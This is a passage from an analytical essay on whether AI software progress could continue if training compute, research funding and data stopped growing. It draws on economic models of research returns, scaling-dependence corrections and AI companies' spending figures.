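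A single tenfold gain would raise capability once and leave the yearly trend unchanged. But the best models have improved about twice as fast since April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. It isn't clear how long this faster improvement can last with a fixed amount of compute. Ho and Berg think the extra training for early reasoning models probably used less than 20% as much compute as pretraining. Starting from 20%, a tenfold expansion would take twice as much compute as pretraining. So developers could expand reinforcement learning using little compute while it was small, but if their total compute were fixed, they would soon have to take compute from pretraining.

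### Whether data can keep improving on a fixed budget

Most of the corpora that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Public text is finite, and better selection can only approach the best subset of the archive. If gains from better selection ran out and model recipes kept improving at the 1.24× a year that Patel and Han measured, effective compute on a fixed training budget would double about every three years, instead of every year and a half at the combined rate for data and recipes.

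The shortage of text is less of a problem for developers who can't scale up their training runs, because a run that doesn't grow needs better tokens rather than more of them. Ho suspects that data quality already explains a good deal of recent progress, because capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 Epoch AI essay without much growth in training compute. He isn't sure this explanation fits the numbers, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

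Developers now produce much of their data. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data-related costs. Some of that money goes to reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a program can check the model's work. Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written data, had revenue of more than \$1 billion in 2025. Paying experts takes money rather than chips, so developers could keep doing it after compute growth slows.

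Synthetic data is different, because generating it takes compute. *Physics of Language Models* uses web text that another model has filtered and rewritten, and reports that stronger data of this kind lets a model learn more skills on the same training budget. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) stretches a fixed corpus with paraphrases, and leaves the compute spent on them out of the total because paraphrasing can happen separately from training. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between paraphrasing and everything else. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel attributes progress mainly to more and better data and to growth in the compute used to produce it. If he is right, data progress would slow along with hardware. His experiment with Han didn't test synthetic data, and they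 consider its effectiveness crucial to whether pretraining will keep improving.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) makes the most detailed case that data will slow software progress without stopping it. It concerns a period when AI systems do most AI research and improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips. It accepts that better data may account for much of measured software progress, and that forecasts based on past rates overestimate the pace if data becomes harder to improve.

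It gives two reasons to expect that. First, developers have so far improved data by drawing on skills that people already have, for instance by filtering out bad text or, as OpenAI reportedly does, by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI systems are better than the best experts, they will have no such source and will have to construct better examples than any they have seen. Second, today's models understand techniques like the Transformer because they have read millions of articles and programs written by people. A technique that an AI system has just invented has no such literature, and purely synthetic substitutes often work worse than mixtures that include some human writing.

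Forethought thinks developers can overcome both problems. People can already write problems that are harder to solve than to check, and training on these can produce answers better than human ones. AI systems could also write better examples by thinking for longer, though this takes more compute. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long. It also argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step took 50% longer, the steps would still get shorter over time.

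That last argument requires the handicap to stay constant. It could grow as AI systems move further beyond human ability, if people became less able to judge the quality of new training problems and answers. Forethought has no measurements of this but points to indirect evidence. In many areas, developers' data is already close to the level of the best human experts. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, which Forethought considers plausible, the effect is probably small.

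## Software progress when training compute is held fixed

Nearly every estimate of software progress comes from years in which training runs grew several-fold annually. If some algorithmic gains are larger in larger training runs, part of the measured rate came from that growth, and a forecaster who applies the full rate to a period of constant compute will predict too much progress. Researchers who have written about this error mostly agree that it makes forecasts too high, but they disagree about its size.

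### The case for a sharp slowdown

Gundlach and colleagues write in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that efficiency gains "require continued compute investment". Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay of February 2026 that the usual models for forecasting software progress assume it comes from researchers' effort, sometimes combined with experiment compute. None that he knows of includes the growth of training runs, so they treat gains that came partly from larger runs as the result of researchers' work.

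Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a gain of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Developers with fixed compute could in principle find innovations that greatly improve training runs of the same size, but Ho thinks this is probably hard, and asks why researchers haven't found them already. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it relies on one set of small experiments and may not apply to progress that comes from better data.

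Josephson describes hardware and algorithms as complements. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from better algorithms to innovations that need scale, but doesn't show how he got that figure. He expects developers with fixed hardware to get only the modest gains from innovations that work at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the gain to innovations that need scale when they extend their curves to the 2025 frontier of training compute.

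Forethought estimates from Gundlach and colleagues' curves that algorithmic efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if training compute grows as it did, but only 155-fold if compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Efficiency would then double about every 13 months instead of every 7. Spreading the gains over a longer period would lower both rates, but the rate at fixed compute would still be about half the rate with growing compute. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which a developer can do only once.

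One reader of the linkpost thought the results made rapid progress through software alone unlikely. Another disagreed, replying that if two changes in how models scale had produced 91% of the gains, nobody could know what effect a third would have.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growing compute inflates measured progress. But he thinks it inflates AI companies' internal estimates only slightly, because companies probably measure progress every few months. He warns that the numbers in his examples are invented.

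In one example, a company discovers mixture-of-experts when its training runs use $10^{22}$ FLOP, a scale at which the technique gives a gain of only 1.1×. The company then increases its training compute a thousandfold, to $10^{25}$ FLOP, where the gain is 4×. An analyst who measures the gain at the end of this period records 4×, which overstates progress at fixed compute, because a company that had stayed at $10^{22}$ FLOP would have gained only 1.1×. Studies that cover many years can make this error because training compute grew enormously over the periods they measure.

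Davidson's main example covers a single year:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, using its 2025 methods.
2. In 2026 it trains a better model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, using its 2026 methods.
3. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model.
4. It divides $10^{26}$ by $3 \times 10^{25}$ and reports a gain of about 3×.

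The result is too high for a forecast with fixed compute, because the company measured its 2026 methods in a run three times larger than the previous one. To correct for this, the company would train a "downscaled" model with the 2026 methods but only $10^{25}$ FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that model, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

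The error stays small because a yearly comparison counts each innovation only once. In 2027, the company measures its progress by comparing its newest methods with those of 2026. If larger training runs have by then widened the 2026 methods' lead over the 2025 methods, the 2027 figure doesn't include that extra lead. A study that kept the 2025 methods as its reference would include it every year.

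### How large the correction is

The same correction can be written as a formula. Let $G(C)$ be how many times more compute the old methods would need to match the new ones when a developer uses the new ones with compute $C$. Suppose compute grows from $C_0$ to $C_1$ between two models. The company measures $G(C_1)$, but a forecast for fixed compute needs $G(C_0)$. If the gain grows as a power $s$ of compute, then

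$$G(C_0) = G(C_1)\left(\frac{C_0}{C_1}\right)^{s}$$

In Davidson's example, $G$ rises from 2.5 to 3.3 while compute triples, so $s$ is about 0.26. The table holds $s$ and the 2.5× gain fixed and varies how much compute grows between the two models. The last column gives growth at fixed compute as a share of measured growth, on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth in compute between the two models | Measured gain | Share left at fixed compute |
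|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3× | 76% |
| 5× | 3.8× | 69% |
| 10× | 4.6× | 60% |
| 1,000× | 15× | 34% |

Frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020, faster than in Davidson's example. At that pace, the yearly correction would remove almost a third of measured growth, compared with about a quarter in his example. The correction would be even larger for a company that kept its training runs the same size for a while and then scaled up suddenly.

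The correction also depends on $s$, which nobody outside the companies knows for recent methods. With $s$ at 0.26, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.8. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the Transformer imply a factor of about 2.4. Tian and colleagues' results for mixture-of-experts imply only about 1.25. That would inflate a yearly estimate by less than a fifth, even if compute grew 5× a year. So Davidson's invented numbers are reasonable, though they may exaggerate the error for a year in which nothing like the Transformer appears.

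The error can also be in the opposite direction. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering the training text helps at small scale but helps less as compute grows, until not filtering works better. For a technique like that, $s$ is negative, so its gain at fixed compute would be larger than the measured gain.

A correction of this size can still change whether models of AI systems improving themselves predict accelerating progress. A common test is whether the returns to research, $r$, are above 1. Analysts often estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Removing 24% of software growth, as in Davidson's example, lowers $r$ by 24%, so any estimate between 1 and about 1.3 would fall below 1.

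Published estimates are close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds such acceleration in 49% of his simulations and describes efficiency progress as "on the knife-edge". He attributes 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to all his other parameters combined.

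### What companies actually measure

In his reply, Davidson says he has heard rumours of gains of 10× a year, and he guesses that companies calculate them by comparing a new model with the previous year's scaling curve. If so, and if compute grew 5× with $s$ at 0.26, the gain at fixed compute would be about 6.6× a year, which would still be very fast.

A company could instead report how much less compute it now needs to match last year's model. If the gain keeps shrinking at smaller budgets, the 2026 methods in Davidson's example would match the 2025 model with about 2.1 times less compute. The same two sets of methods give a gain of 3.3×, 2.5× or 2.1×, depending on whether the company compares them at the new budget, the old budget or the old level of performance. The 2.1× is too low for a forecast of the frontier at fixed compute, because the company could use its whole budget and get the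 2.5×. A forecaster who doesn't know which calculation produced a rumoured figure can't tell which way to correct it.

### Innovations that need larger runs to be found

Davidson's correction shows how well the 2026 methods work with 2025's compute, but not whether researchers would have found those methods if training runs had never grown. Forethought suggests thinking of innovations as separate pools, each of which opens up when training runs reach a certain size. Researchers then gradually exhaust a pool as more of them can afford runs of that size. On this view, a company with fixed compute would still get the full benefit of its latest discoveries at first, but would find fewer new ones over time.

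Larger runs also make a good idea easier to recognise. A new method has to beat a standard one that researchers have tuned for years, and if its advantage grows with compute, it wins more clearly in a larger run. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026. A badly built Transformer might lose to an LSTM at a small scale, but with 2026 levels of compute it would win by a huge margin. The margin might be 100× rather than the 1,000× a well-built one would achieve, but somebody would almost certainly notice it.

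Small tests can also overstate an innovation's value. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss what this means for automated AI researchers, who might have small experiment budgets.

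The pools could also make forecasts based on past rates too pessimistic. Forethought points out that if each level of compute opens up different innovations, the number found at one level is weak evidence of the number available at the next. Researchers whose compute stopped growing at $10^{32}$ FLOP might find many methods that nobody could have found at $10^{27}$. Scale-dependence therefore weakens any forecast based on past rates, whether of fast or slow progress.

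A downscaled model could also understate what a company with fixed compute would achieve, because developers chose the 2026 methods for runs of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data behind these calculations. The most useful release would cover several generations of methods, each used to train models with several amounts of compute, including the amount used in the previous generation's largest run. Outside researchers could then calculate each generation's gain at both the new and the old amounts of compute, and see how fast the difference grows. The company would need to retune each method for the smaller runs, or the newer methods would look worse than they are. It would also need to test the models after post-training, because pretraining loss leaves out much of the recent improvement.

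The closest public equivalent is Patel and Han's comparison of yearly recipes and text. It holds compute fixed, but at $10^{19}$ FLOP, a million times less than the runs in Davidson's example. A company that already has scaling curves for its older methods would need only a few extra runs, and training the downscaled model in his example takes a third as much compute as training the 2026 model.

Downscaled models can't show whether researchers would make the same discoveries without larger runs. To test this, Ho suggests observing what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute. A company could, for example, limit one team to runs of a fixed size for a year and compare its discoveries with those of an unrestricted team. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that experiments are now the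 best way to improve the evidence.

Companies have begun to publish some relevant data, though not the data Davidson wants. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text from its own codebase, measured by log-perplexity, another name for loss. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and one recent model reached about 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

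OpenAI's post doesn't include how much compute each model used, so outsiders can't separate the gains from software and scale. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied the research it had accumulated while also increasing compute. If so, the yearly comparisons in Davidson's example would work badly here, because OpenAI added the research and the extra compute at the same time.

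The figures may also be unreliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the post may not correct for this. He adds that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This could mean that OpenAI's new methods needed larger runs to be useful, or that the company didn't use its best methods in a major pretraining run until 2026. OpenAI could test this by training a model with its 2026 methods and GPT-4's compute, about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A loss well below 0.91 would mean that much of the improvement didn't depend on larger runs.

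## Models of research output: experiment compute, researchers and money

Whether developers could keep finding new methods on a fixed budget depends on how much software progress comes from growth in researchers, experiment compute and money. Economists have a standard model for estimating this.

### The idea-production model

Economists developed the model, often called the Jones model, to explain how research raises productivity in a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it is

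$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is software efficiency and $R$ is research input, the useful research work done per year. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at the same time. It should be at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further improvement becomes as software gets better. If $\beta$ is 0, a constant research input raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If $\beta$ is 1, the same input adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking.

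Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A = A^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$. Suppose research input grows at a steady rate $g$. Then $R^{\lambda}$ grows at $\lambda g$ while $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks at $\beta g_A$, and the growth rate of efficiency settles where the two cancel:

$$\lambda g = \beta g_A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g = r\,g$$

The ratio $r$ measures the returns to research. If $r$ is 1 and research input triples every year, software efficiency also triples every year. If research input then grows only 1.5× a year, software progress slows to 1.5× a year too, over several years. With $\beta$ at 1, software would still be improving at about 2× a year one year after the slowdown, and at about 1.55× a year after five years.

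### Constant research input

If research input stops growing altogether, software efficiency keeps rising but more slowly each year. Let $g_0$ be its growth rate when the plateau begins and $A_0$ its level. The model then reduces to $dA/dt = g_0 A_0^{\beta}A^{1-\beta}$, and its solution is

$$A(t) = A_0\,(1+\beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$$

The table starts from Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 3× a year, which makes $g_0 = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

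| Years after research input stops growing | If 3× a year had continued | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 2.4× | 2.1× |
| 2 | 9× | 4.4× | 3.2× |
| 3 | 27× | 7× | 4.3× |
| 5 | 243× | 14× | 6.5× |
| 10 | 59,000× | 42× | 12× |

If $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, software efficiency is proportional to all the research ever done, so it keeps rising after research input plateaus. Because input had been growing so fast, all the research done before the plateau equals only about 11 months of work at the plateau's rate. Five more years at that rate add 5.5 times as much research as was done before the plateau, so efficiency rises 6.5-fold. In the fifth year, however, it rises by only 20%.

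Even if progress started at the faster rate of 10× a year, which is Ho's guess, five years of constant input would give a total gain of only 12.5× if $\beta$ is 1 and 46× if $\beta$ is 0.5, compared with 100,000× if the 10× pace continued.

The constant-input formula contains $\beta$ but not $r$, while most empirical work estimates only $r = \lambda/\beta$. Past data on software and research input can determine this ratio fairly well without showing whether both exponents are large or both small. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025) that the individual exponents are hard to estimate. Some earlier estimates of $\lambda$ even came out above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. So the existing data don't show which of the last two columns is closer to the truth.

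### Estimates of the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ in two ways, first using the number of published papers to measure research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate of $r$ was above 1 in each field, but the uncertainty was very large. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measured research effort by the number of human researchers and likewise concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

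Paper counts miss a lot, since language models use ideas from computer vision and from companies that don't publish. Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured research input directly, using OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. If $\epsilon_K$ is the percentage by which research input rises when experiment compute rises by 1%, then

$$r = \frac{g_A}{\epsilon_K\,g_K + (1-\epsilon_K)\,g_L}$$

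Here $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of compute and staff. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7× a year ($g_K \approx 1.3$) and its headcount about 2.3× ($g_L \approx 0.85$). The estimate uses compute's share of research spending for $\epsilon_K$, since the two should be equal in a competitive market. OpenAI's 2024 budget had \$700 million for salaries and \$1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75%. The estimate uses two thirds, which is between these figures. With software improving 3× a year ($g_A \approx 1.1$), $r$ is about 0.96.

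The value of $r$ depends heavily on the software estimate. Ho's later guess of 10× a year would raise it to about 2.0. But part of any measured gain came from larger training runs and is counted as a result of research, which overstates $r$. If the 3.7× is growth in dollars rather than operations, then research input grew faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed, since compute got cheaper, and $r$ is lower. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute probably grow more slowly, so including that research in the input would raise $r$. Ho and Whitfill add that the model comes from work on economies growing a few percent a year and may not describe a field whose inputs multiply annually.

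Under the formula with $r$ at 0.96, software would improve about 2.3× a year if headcount stopped growing and compute kept its recent pace, but only about 1.3× a year if compute stopped growing and headcount kept its pace. The difference is large because compute grew faster than headcount and has twice the weight. These figures assume that companies can always make up for less compute by hiring more people, though each additional hire makes up for less.

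### Whether researchers can replace experiment compute

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If the price of researchers rises 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by $\sigma$%. The usual formula for combining experiment compute $K$ and researchers $L$ into research input is

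$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much weight compute has. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of either one can keep raising output without limit. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling. At exactly 1 the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, the Cobb-Douglas form that the calculations for OpenAI used. The table gives the two inputs equal weight, holds compute fixed, and shows how much research input rises as a company adds researchers.

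| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Davidson notes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that the 0.83 case would cap the speed-up at about 30×, even if an unlimited number of superhuman AI systems joined the research. For small changes, this case is almost the same as Cobb-Douglas, so the two would be hard to distinguish using evidence from ordinary hiring.

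The elasticity could be high because better researchers can design and choose experiments more carefully, and learn from small runs what others would learn from large ones. But someone eventually has to test an idea, and some ideas fail only at large scale, which argues for a low elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 and acknowledges that this makes human scientists fairly easy to replace with compute.

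*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure $\sigma$ for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of staff, pay, compute and compute prices from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated how much each company's compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to pay. Their estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

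They also tried a version based on how many experiments near the size of the largest training run a company can afford. The estimated elasticity then fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

Both versions use the same data, but they disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay while large experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their research spending rose, as happens when buyers can easily swap one input for another. But training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as happens when buyers can't do without something.

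The data are weakest where the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. That ratio comes from one report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, so the second estimate can't show the effect of changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. It explains 98% of the variation, but partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

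Taken literally, the second estimate also conflicts with the data on past software progress. If large experiments and researchers were perfect complements, and the number of large experiments stayed constant, research input wouldn't have grown from 2014 to 2024. With any positive $\beta$, software progress should then have slowed throughout the decade, but Ho and colleagues' data show no such slowdown. Either companies ran more large experiments over time, or researchers can partly substitute for such experiments, or software can progress quickly without growing inputs.

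The first estimate isn't secure either. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7, when the data start in 2020. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but calculating compute prices differently gave 0.89, which is below 1. Later work hasn't settled the matter. In a 2026 paper for GovAI, Tadepalli notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves it out of the model.

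Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead of more statistical analysis of existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and testing how well methods from small runs work in large ones. They admit that running the second experiment at the frontier takes about as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much. They also suggest checking whether past innovations came mostly from companies with the most compute or from the same few people wherever they worked. One reader doubted that the machine-learning literature lacks the data they want, and thought it would be more useful to study what stops AI systems from doing particular research tasks.

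### The compute behind past innovations

Adding up the compute used for past discoveries is a more direct way to judge how much research depends on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in all its experiments and the speed of the hardware its researchers used.

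Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The experiments for the original Transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine innovations used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to check its quality. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's memory across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

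Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under strict compute limits of the kind governments might impose on AI research. Limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. He thinks these figures overstate the effect of a limit, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully or run their hardware for longer.

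Barnett's estimates also understate the compute needed to develop innovations because he counted only published experiments, leaving out failed ideas, preliminary tests and later checks at larger scale. His list also excludes post-training and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private. He gives each innovation equal weight, so "half of the innovations" could account for much more or much less than half of the efficiency gains.

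For a developer whose compute stops growing, the growth in compute per innovation matters more than how much each innovation uses now. In his data, compute per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) among innovations that used a significant amount of compute. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more on each innovation. If the trend continued, the median innovation of this kind would take $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028. Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much, so a leading developer would still have enough compute for many such innovations. But if compute per innovation kept growing at that rate while a developer's total compute stayed flat, the developer would have enough for only about a hundredth as many after five years.

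That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. Researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, in which case their use would stop growing when the supply did. They could also turn to innovations that take less compute to develop, as Barnett suggests.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Leading developers spend far more on research than Barnett's figures suggest. Based on reports in The Information and The New York Times, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about \$3 billion for training and \$2 billion for research. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs for released models made up 9.6% of the total. The rest went to test runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never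 released. At about \$2 per chip-hour, the remaining \$4.5 billion would be enough to rent roughly 250,000 H100s for a year.

Two Chinese companies that listed their shares in January 2026 show a similar pattern on much smaller budgets. Z.ai spent \$216 million on research compute, about 12.3% of it on final training runs. MiniMax spent \$141 million, about 22.6% of it on final runs. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, which is a lower limit. These shares measure spending rather than operations, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

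These figures don't support Whitfill and Wu's one-to-three ratio of research to training compute. The ratio comes from what OpenAI labels "training", and most of that money also seems to have been spent on exploration. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't have affected Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the actual ratio had stayed constant over time, but nobody has published figures showing that it did.

### What a funding plateau would limit

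Companies pay for compute, researchers and data from the same budget. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown to show how three companies spent their money in 2025. The figures for Anthropic are based on press reports of the company's projections and don't separate staff from other costs.

| Company and period | Total spending | Research and development compute | Compute for serving users | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
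| Anthropic, 2025 | \$9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | Not reported separately |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | \$314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | \$312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% |

At MiniMax and Z.ai, compute makes up about three quarters of combined spending on staff and research compute, close to the upper end of Ho and Whitfill's range for OpenAI. Investors paid for most of this spending, as revenue covered 17% of MiniMax's spending and 9% of Z.ai's. If investment stopped, their research would shrink rather than just stop growing.

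Anthropic's revenue rose from \$1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to \$16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its spending on compute rose from \$2.3 billion to \$8.95 billion. At least \$5.9 billion of the 2026 spending went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, about five times as much as a year before. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports an operating loss of \$693 million, so customers now pay for most of the company's research. For a company like this, a plateau would come from slower revenue growth as much as from cautious investors.

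If budgets stopped growing, a lab could employ only the same number of researchers each year, or fewer if pay rose. This would be an abrupt change for OpenAI, whose headcount had been more than doubling annually. A constant compute budget would still buy about 1.5× as many operations each year as the year before, because chips keep improving. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the model, with $r$ at 0.96, better chips alone would sustain software progress of about 1.3× a year. If researchers and compute were strong complements, the fixed number of researchers would keep progress below that rate.

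Data is the input whose price is least likely to fall, because much of its cost is expert labour. A developer with a constant budget would still add to its stock of data every year, since it can reuse tasks and examples it has already paid for. But each year's addition would be a smaller share of the stock.

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, its contracts would keep chips arriving for years, but paying for them could leave less money for hiring and data. Anthropic has committed more than \$500 billion to six partners over about a decade, by Daily Sabah's count, and Tom's Hardware puts its total commitments at roughly \$800 billion. Many of the agreements require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would cost about \$103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue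 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has \$131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

AI compute has not yet plateaued. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about \$50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI also analyzed Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, because lenders accept Anthropic's promises of future payment when established suppliers take on part of the risk.

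### What a developer could do with the chips it already has

When spending stops growing, a developer could still move some of its existing chips to experiments. Cancelling final training runs would free little compute. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024 and used the money for research, its spending on experiments would have risen by about 11%. Serving users takes more compute, at most 27% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, but cutting it would reduce the revenue that pays for everything else. Anthropic says demand already exceeds its capacity. Any such shift would also raise experiment compute only once, whereas OpenAI's compute spending had been growing 3.7× every year.

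Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, which could partly offset a fixed supply of compute. The model captures this by multiplying experiment compute by software efficiency, so research input keeps rising on the same chips. With a two-thirds weight on compute, this lowers $\beta$ to $\beta - \tfrac{2}{3}\lambda$.

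If experiments need less compute as software improves, past research input grew faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed, so $r$ has to be re-estimated from their growth rates. It falls from 0.96 to about 0.58. Five years with the same chips and staff would then make software about 11 times more efficient with $\beta$ at 1, compared with 6.5 times if experiments kept needing the same compute. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the gain would be about 25 times instead of 14.

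Whether developers would get this benefit depends on how large their experiments have to be. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms raise the effective compute of experiments and of final training runs by the same proportion. Better algorithms therefore don't let a developer run more experiments at close to the size of its largest training run. But if researchers can test ideas on models only as capable as last year's, each test takes less compute as software improves.

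## Developers who advanced without much more training compute

Economic models of research are hard to test when every input grows at once. In a few cases, developers improved their AI models while one kind of compute stayed flat or fell. OpenAI built GPT-5 with a smaller final training run than the model before it. Chinese developers have worked since 2022 under limits on the chips they can buy. Volunteers in a public contest train small models on the same eight chips every time. Each case is a little like a natural experiment, but in all of them some other input to research kept growing or came from elsewhere.

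### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

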